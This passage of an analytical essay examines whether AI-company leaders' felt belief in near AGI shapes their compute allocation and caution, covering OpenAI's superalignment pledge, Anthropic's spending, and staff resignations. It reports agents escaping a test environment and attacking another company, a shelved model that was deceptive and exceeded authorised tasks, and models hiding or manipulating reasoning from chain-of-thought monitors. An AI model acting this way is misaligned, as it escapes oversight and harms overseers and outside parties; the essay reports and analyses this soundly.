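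He did commit his own time. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced that he had made superintelligence alignment his "core research focus" and would lead a new team with Jan Leike. Commercial interest is a poor explanation, because a chief scientist's time is valuable and this work would bring in no money soon. Felt belief is a better one, particularly given what he was telling his staff.

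One sentence in the announcement illustrates the gap between felt and abstract belief: "While superintelligence seems far off now, we believe it could arrive this decade." OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years by building an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then running it at a huge scale. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

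The team lasted about ten months. It never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives helped make the decisions. The team, which had about 25 people at the end, still published a paper on using a weaker AI to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

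Nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed several possibilities, from 20% in each of the four years to almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. The pledge also covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the readings would work out like this:

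| Way of counting the 20% | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little before dissolving it in May 2024 without breaking its promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027. But if OpenAI had worked out how it would keep the promise, it could have told the team which reading it meant.

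OpenAI didn't comment for Kahn's article. It responded that summer, after five US senators sent a letter asking whether it would honor the pledge. According to NDTV, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety research over multiple years. Altman then wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

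The original wording partly supports Altman, because OpenAI promised the computing power for the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described this work as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products like ChatGPT. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes that existing work, Altman's version of the promise is much easier to keep than the one OpenAI announced.

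This is the strongest known case of a company failing to allocate resources to match its stated belief. OpenAI chose the 20% figure itself and could deliver it without anyone else's permission. Uncertainty doesn't excuse the failure either. Someone who thinks advanced AI is 60% likely to arrive soon can reasonably keep saving for a pension in case she is wrong, but OpenAI's leaders had presumably already allowed for being wrong when they chose 20% rather than 50%.

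Commercial interest is probably the best explanation for where the chips went, since ChatGPT had millions of users, OpenAI was competing for more, and Leike's complaint was about products. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever helped fire Altman and lost his influence. They thought he had been the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for its computing power. If they are right, the pledge depended heavily on one man who felt the AGI and could make other executives listen. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning, which would mean that even Sutskever's backing hadn't been enough.

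These sources were anonymous and may have been biased, since they wanted more chips for their own project. Altman and Brockman also had a different idea of how to prepare. In their reply to Leike, they emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building much more than working out in theory how to control future ones. Someone who felt very strongly that AGI was near could still agree with them. So the case shows that OpenAI didn't act on its announcement, but not whether Altman expected superintelligence that decade.

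OpenAI kept the part of the plan that involved an automated researcher. In 2023 it wanted to build one for alignment, and in 2026 it argued that its automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. Such a system would help OpenAI build better models whether or not it solved alignment. OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that set aside chips for alignment work.

### Belief without preparation

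Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led a team that considered how the company and society should prepare for AGI (Fortune, 2024). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote, "In short, neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," and added that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial.

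If Brundage was right about the leadership, the people running OpenAI expected to build AGI, agreed that they weren't ready for it, and carried on. They could still have been planning well if AGI was some way off in 2024. Brundage distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready in time. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

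Whether a company is on track depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose it takes four years, the time OpenAI had allowed for superalignment, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. A company that starts now has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of being caught unprepared. If it waits two years, the chance rises to 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). Leaders who accept these numbers have a strong reason to start early, even if they think AGI will probably take a decade.

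The gap is easy to live with partly because every frontier developer shares it. An executive can admit that none of them is ready without admitting to being worse than a competitor. People can agree with that in a meeting and move on to the next item, which is roughly how they would act if they explicitly believed AGI was coming but didn't feel it. But executives who did feel AGI approaching might act the same way if they thought, as Altman and Brockman apparently did, that they could learn how to prepare only by testing each new model.

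OpenAI dissolved Brundage's team when he left and moved its members elsewhere. Some of the team's projects were due to go to a mission alignment team under Josh Achiam, which OpenAI later disbanded too. Apart from Achiam, that team had six or seven people, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", studying how AGI would change the world. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, but the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had also fallen. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that it had once been about 30 and was about 16 by August 2024, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He thought the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for what that entailed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

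The way people choose jobs may make this worse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world. If people with that belief tend to join policy and safety teams, they will often have to ask for chips from executives who feel it less.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", even though the company's founders had cared about both computing power and values from the start. Curi and colleagues report that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but wasn't clearly on track. By then, his colleagues were doing a good part of their research with AI. Brundage had made a very similar statement two years earlier as he left a different company, whereas Hubinger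 was staying at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz thinks the whole industry has underinvested in alignment, "even at Anthropic", and that this has begun to cost the companies money. Anthropic had to return to an earlier point in training its Mythos model after an alignment mistake. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. If such failures keep delaying products, companies will have a business reason to prepare for AGI, and it will matter less whether their leaders feel it is near.

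The companies have also tried to prepare by writing rules in advance. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and similar policies at OpenAI and Anthropic link safeguards to what a model can do. Such a policy can turn an explicit belief into action, because a model's test results can trigger it even when everyone at the company feels calm. But the companies adopted these policies voluntarily, and Pachocki wants governments and outside auditors to enforce something like them.

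Google DeepMind is harder to judge than the other two. Its published framework is evidence that the company takes the possibility of very capable AI seriously enough to write rules for it, but doesn't show how the company divides its chips or what its researchers expect. At least one of them, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect AGI soon.

### What $900 billion says about belief

Spending looks like a better test of belief than announcements, because it costs far more. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported in October that Anthropic also planned to set up its own data centres. By early November its filing listed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

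An executive could promise this much money without really expecting AGI, if they expected enough revenue growth to cover it. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Fortune put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. Revenue a little over one and a half times as high would cover the average, though it would leave nothing for salaries or other costs. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already risen from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion within months, mostly because of demand from businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*.

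Anthropic had also been short of chips. Parekh describes in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* how the company rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A company that can't serve its existing customers will want more computing power whatever it believes about AI in 2030.

A simple calculation shows why outsiders can't work back from the size of the bet to the belief behind it. Suppose that each dollar of extra computing power brings in *r* dollars if demand booms and nothing if it doesn't, and that the chance of a boom is *p*. Buying it pays on average when

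*p* × *r* > 1

The company should buy if it thinks a boom is more than 50% likely when *r* is 2, or more than 25% likely when *r* is 4. Demand could boom because AGI arrives or because millions of businesses want a better coding assistant. One company might see a 50% chance of a boom from AGI and a 5% chance of an ordinary boom, while another sees 10% and 45%. Both put the total chance of a boom at 55%, so if *r* is 2, both should sign the same contract.

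The ability to cancel also makes a large bet easier to justify. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion, or about 24%, depended on conditions or came with rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If Anthropic could cancel that part at no cost when demand fell short, the chance of a boom needed to justify the bet, with *r* at 2, would fall from 50% to about 43%.

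The length of the contracts is also ambiguous evidence. About half of the spending falls after 2030, and some payments continue until 2045. Someone who feels that AI will transform the world by 2028 might find it odd to sign a contract that runs until 2045. But she might also want as many chips as possible for that world, and data centre owners may insist on long contracts anyway.

OpenAI's spending is no easier to interpret. It has signed large computing deals on the premise that it will bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. The Generative AI Newsletter relays a Wall Street Journal report that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was worried that the company might not be able to meet more than $600 billion of commitments. OpenAI called that framing "ludicrous". If the report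 is right, a company can commit to enormous spending while one of its most senior executives has doubts about paying for it, so the spending can't show what everyone in charge feels.

Felt belief and commercial interest also give AI companies reasons to tell governments the same things. In a letter about supplying computing power to the United States, OpenAI calls computing power "the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future". Either feeling the AGI or selling access to AI would give the company a reason to write that.

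How a company divides its chips would be better evidence of felt belief than how many it buys. While chips are scarce, a chip used for an alignment experiment can't be used to serve a customer, and it would be hard to explain by commercial interest why a company turned away paying customers for years to prepare for AGI. The refusals that Kahn's sources described at OpenAI were decisions about how to divide chips. Companies could publish each quarter the share of computing power that they give to customers, to building the next model and to alignment, alongside their leaders' timelines for AGI. If the share for alignment stayed the same while those timelines fell from ten years to two, the leaders would need to explain why.

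## Does feeling it make people at AI companies more cautious?

Some people at AI companies have become more cautious as AGI came to feel real to them, while others have concluded that they should build it faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the feeling ought to make people more cautious. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes."

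He had used the same verb, "internalize," for OpenAI's 2017 lesson about computing power, which made the company hurry to get more chips. "The stakes" he now wants people to internalize are different, because they include the chance that very capable AI goes badly wrong. Someone can feel sure that AGI is coming without feeling that danger.

### Pachocki's case for slowing down

His argument depends on both the high stakes and the weakness of current safety methods. Developers mainly use two methods to align a model. They can reward it for following a written set of principles, which works well on average but may fail in situations unlike those in its training. They can also build on the decent behaviour in the human writing it first learned from, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to find reasons to abandon that behaviour.

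Since neither method is reliable, developers also have to watch what their models are doing. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says the method is getting less dependable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI does have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

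He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared safety standards, and he says OpenAI will, on its own if necessary, hold back further scaling.

"Maximum speed" and "much longer" are vague, and hardly anyone defends racing regardless of the consequences, so a person could accept Pachocki's sentence and change nothing. On 28 August, nine days before the essay came out, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). It would be stronger evidence of caution if people who feel the stakes turned out to be more willing than their colleagues to slow down when they had something to lose by it.

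The word "internalizes" also makes Pachocki's claim hard to test. If someone keeps racing, he could always reply that she hasn't really internalized the stakes, so no case could count against the claim. A fair test needs evidence of what people felt that is independent of how fast they worked.

### Who felt it and who urged restraint

The people whose feelings are best documented don't line up neatly:

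| | Urged restraint or worked on the danger | Urged speed or carried on |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt it** | Pachocki, Jacob Coxon | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| **Didn't feel it** | Joe Carlsmith, before 2023 | The OpenAI staff Jan Leike addressed, by his account |

Coxon's case fits Pachocki's claim best. He is a mathematician who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he left because he had concluded that AI was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. Asked whether he regretted his earlier work, he said "definitely", and added that it "takes some time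 to fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of the whole thing going wrong.

Aschenbrenner is the main counterexample. AGI had come to feel real to him too, but he argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China, partly so that it could use its lead to work on safety. Carlsmith worked for years on a danger that didn't feel real to him, so people don't need the feeling to be careful. The staff in the last cell are the weakest evidence, because only Leike has described how they felt.

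These cases refute the claim that feeling always leads to caution, or that caution always requires feeling. They can't show whether feeling makes caution more likely. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Of the 200 who feel that AGI is near, 50 want to slow down, and of the 800 who don't feel it, 80 want to. Those who feel it would be two and a half times as likely to favour a slowdown (25% against 10%), even though 150 people feel it and don't want to slow down, and 80 want to slow down without feeling it. Nobody has counts like these for a real company.

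Pachocki's place in the table is less certain than it looks. He spent his sleepless night at the office in mid-2023 and called publicly for slowdowns three years later, so the feeling alone can't have been enough to make him do it. One precaution does date from around the time of that night. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up, which would have spoiled it for monitoring. Pachocki admits in a footnote that hiding it also made the model harder for competitors to copy.

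Coxon also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first." If he is right, taking the danger more seriously has not kept Anthropic out of the race. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks.

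His comparison has limits. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also said that frequent leaks at OpenAI made people there guarded, so it was hard to tell what executives really thought. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. So Anthropic may be more careful than OpenAI and still be moving too fast for him.

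### When feeling it is a reason to hurry

A simple model helps explain how two people can feel the same thing and disagree about how fast to go. Suppose a company has one rival, and each can race or slow down. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of building AGI first. If the company slows down alone, its chance falls to 20%. The company believes its own AGI would have a 20% chance of leading to disaster if it raced and a 10% chance if it slowed down. It trusts its rival less, and puts the chances for its rival's AGI at 40% and 20%.

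| | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 30% |
| The company slows down alone | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 | 34% |
| Both slow down | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 15% |

On these numbers, racing is slightly safer than slowing down alone. Suppose the company's chief executive has a sleepless night, and a disaster then seems ten times as terrible to her. Both options now seem ten times worse, so racing is still the better of the two, and she has a stronger reason to race than before. She also has a much stronger reason to seek an agreement, which would halve the risk.

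Her best choice depends mostly on how much she distrusts the rival. If she thought its AGI would be exactly as safe as her own, the chance of disaster would be 20% if both raced and 18% if she slowed down alone. She should race only if she thinks a racing rival's AGI would lead to disaster more than about 27% of the time.

Coxon says people at Anthropic race because they think no competitor would act as responsibly as they would. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, so companies may well be judging themselves too favorably. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that what he had seen sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people then used to justify pressing ahead.

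Feeling the danger should make people more careful when they already believe that slowing down would reduce it but money stops them. In the version with the equally safe rival, a company that slows down alone lowers the risk by two percentage points and loses a lot of business. An executive who can picture the disaster might give up that business to lower the risk, while one who thinks of it as a figure in a report might not.

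Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, applied the logic of the first two rows to countries. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on the day Coxon resigned, in remarks quoted by Curi and colleagues. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. He evidently thinks the stakes are enormous and concludes that America must hurry. But his argument is only against pausing alone, and doesn't apply to an agreement under which China would slow down too. A country with a comfortable lead could also use some of it for safety without falling behind, as Aschenbrenner had suggested.

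### Leaving and staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon within hours. He agreed that people there really do believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, but he kept working at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that both men accepted the same reasoning about the race, but only Hubinger could keep working under it.

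Their jobs may explain more of the difference than their feelings do. Coxon's research made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safer. Even if they agreed about everything and wanted only to reduce the danger, it could make sense for Coxon to stop working and Hubinger to continue. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, says he stays because he hopes his research will lower the chance of extinction.

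Marks also says that more senior employees at AI developers in general tend to be more concerned. They may be more concerned because they know more. Senior staff have the most influence over how fast a company moves, so if concern reliably produced caution, these companies should already be slowing down. But senior staff also usually own more shares, and Marks says that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear less responsible competitors.

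The plainest example is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", then published a plan to keep building. The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled by the reaction at Anthropic and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. Many outsiders presumably expect anyone who gives such odds to stop at once. Amodei's position is consistent if he thinks the odds would be worse without Anthropic, but as its head he also has a strong interest in believing that.

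Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, rejects this reasoning. In an open letter published on 8 October 2026, he urged researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information the public doesn't have. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

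Pachocki unintentionally gives Bengio some support. His essay claims that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with progress in AI generally, and its first example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was also essential to making early AI assistants. A safety researcher's departure might slow the race if her work mostly helps her company sell a better model, but it would make the race more dangerous without slowing it much if she mostly catches dangerous behaviour that nobody else would look for. Hubinger and Bengio could feel the same way about AGI and still disagree about which effect leaving would have.

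Bengio's history is good evidence for Pachocki's claim. For a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he "couldn't face the fact" that his life's work might do harm. After ChatGPT appeared, he realised that AI was much further along than he had assumed. He found it unbearable to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance, and he has worked on the dangers of AI ever since. But his feelings and his estimate of AI's progress seem to have changed together, so either could have led him to that work. As a university professor, he could also change his subject without resigning from a company or giving up shares. And he uses the letter to recruit readers to efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

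He thinks many people at the companies lack a sense that their choices matter. Coxon had told Booth that his colleagues broadly agreed with him about the risks, and that a kind of fatalism kept them in their jobs. They had accepted that the race would happen whatever they did, so they tried to do their own work as safely as they could. Bengio quotes this in his letter and also writes that the chief executives' actions "are not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice." A fatalist may feel more strongly than any colleague that AGI is coming and still see no point in slowing down.

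Coxon may have slowed the work very little by leaving, since Anthropic can hire other pretraining researchers. He had much more effect on public attention. His posts had 169 million views within days, by paddo's count, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation received.

### A shelved model and a proposed limit

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

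This caution put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and businesses that gave it access to their files would soon have complained. A company that cared only about its reputation might have held it back too. The standards also existed before the tests, so they could have stopped the release even if nobody at OpenAI had strong feelings at the time. The delay was fairly short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

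On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

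OpenAI wants to measure progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. It comes from the average surprise, in bits, of each word (or piece of a word) that the model has to predict:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise)

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1/8 has an average surprise of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is precise, but companies could compare their scores only if they all used the same text. It also measures prediction rather than danger, and two models with the same score can behave very differently after further training. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it wants to tie the first threshold to how well people can keep monitoring the models.

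The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed it, or what would happen if one didn't. It is even less specific than OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its chips for superalignment, which was hard to enforce because nobody had said how to calculate the fifth. OpenAI also wouldn't have to give anything up under the proposal until its competitors agreed.

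OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That cost makes the pause better evidence than the proposal. But the pause came straight after an AI agent had escaped from its training environment, so alarm at that specific failure explains it at least as well as a general feeling about AGI.

Altman and Brockman were already interested in such limits in 2023, when they and Ilya Sutskever wrote a post on governing superintelligence. They called for strong public oversight and admitted that OpenAI didn't yet know how to design it. This suggests they didn't invent their caution in response to the events of 2026. It also means they held these views through three years in which OpenAI moved about as fast as it could.

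### Other explanations for the caution

In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Any company would add safeguards after an incident like that, whatever its staff felt about the future.

But people often come to feel something because of an event. The incident made the loss of human control over AI, which had sounded like science fiction, seem plausible to Coxon. If he became cautious because the incident made the danger vivid, then the incident and the feeling were both causes. There was also concern inside the companies before that month. Nolan reports that in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

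Outside pressure also grew. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) links the resignation to a public backlash over data centres and to the November midterm elections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says that more senior people had given much the same warning as Coxon at least four times since 2023, and that mainly the politics and the size of the audience had changed. So companies may have started to sound more worried because more people were listening.

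They also had a legal reason. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires companies that do this to disclose serious risks to investors. If a danger materialises, an executive who warned loudly about it is in a better position than one who played it down.

Sceptics explain warnings about all-powerful AI as a way to make the product sound impressive. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports this view alongside Coxon's denial that his fears were a "marketing stunt". His finances support his denial. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, giving up a stake in a company whose valuation could reportedly approach $2 trillion. He still has shares in OpenAI, but calling OpenAI irresponsible seems unlikely to raise their price.

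The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the public-relations theory was demonstrably false, because these concerns are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. In his testimony (openparliament.ca), he allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mostly desperate because they are "a few years away from building something they are scared of." He says they want somebody to step in and defuse the race but generally don't believe anyone can. Marcus (2026) dismisses talk of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but he still thinks Coxon's posts are useful testimony about what people at the two companies believe.

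The fear is probably real in many cases, but a company with frightened leaders can still work against restraint. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, responded to OpenAI's warnings by pointing out that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. He didn't show in that remark that OpenAI was doing this, but he gave a good reason to compare a company's warnings with its lobbying. While Bessent is saying that America can't pause, a company can ask for strict rules without much fear of getting them. Its lobbyists' position on a bill that might pass is better evidence of what the company wants.

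### How to tell whether feeling made the difference

A company could run an experiment before its next big release. It would give 40 managers the same written results about the new model and let a randomly chosen half also spend an afternoon using it. All 40 would then write down how soon they expect AGI, how likely they think a disaster is, how much they trust their rivals, and how bad the safety test results would have to be for them to delay the release. If the managers who had used the model would delay over less serious results than the others, but gave the same probabilities, feeling would be the natural explanation. If their probabilities also differed, they might simply have learned something from using the model.

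Managers can support a delay when it is hypothetical but oppose a real one, so the company would also need to track their actual decisions. It could ask staff every few months how real AGI seems to them, then record who later argues for a delay, moves to safety work, or leaves. The fairest comparison would be between people on the same team with similar shareholdings, model access and AGI timelines, since Coxon and Hubinger differed in too many other ways.

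The timing of slowdowns would help too. So far, OpenAI has paused after agents escaped and shelved a model after it failed tests. Events and incentives would be a poor explanation if a developer slowed down with no recent incident and no bill before Congress, while its competitors were gaining customers, and dated memos showed its leaders arguing for the slowdown because they had begun to take their own forecasts seriously. If the caution of 2026 fades once people forget the summer's incidents, although timelines stay as short as they are now, then the incidents probably caused most of that caution.
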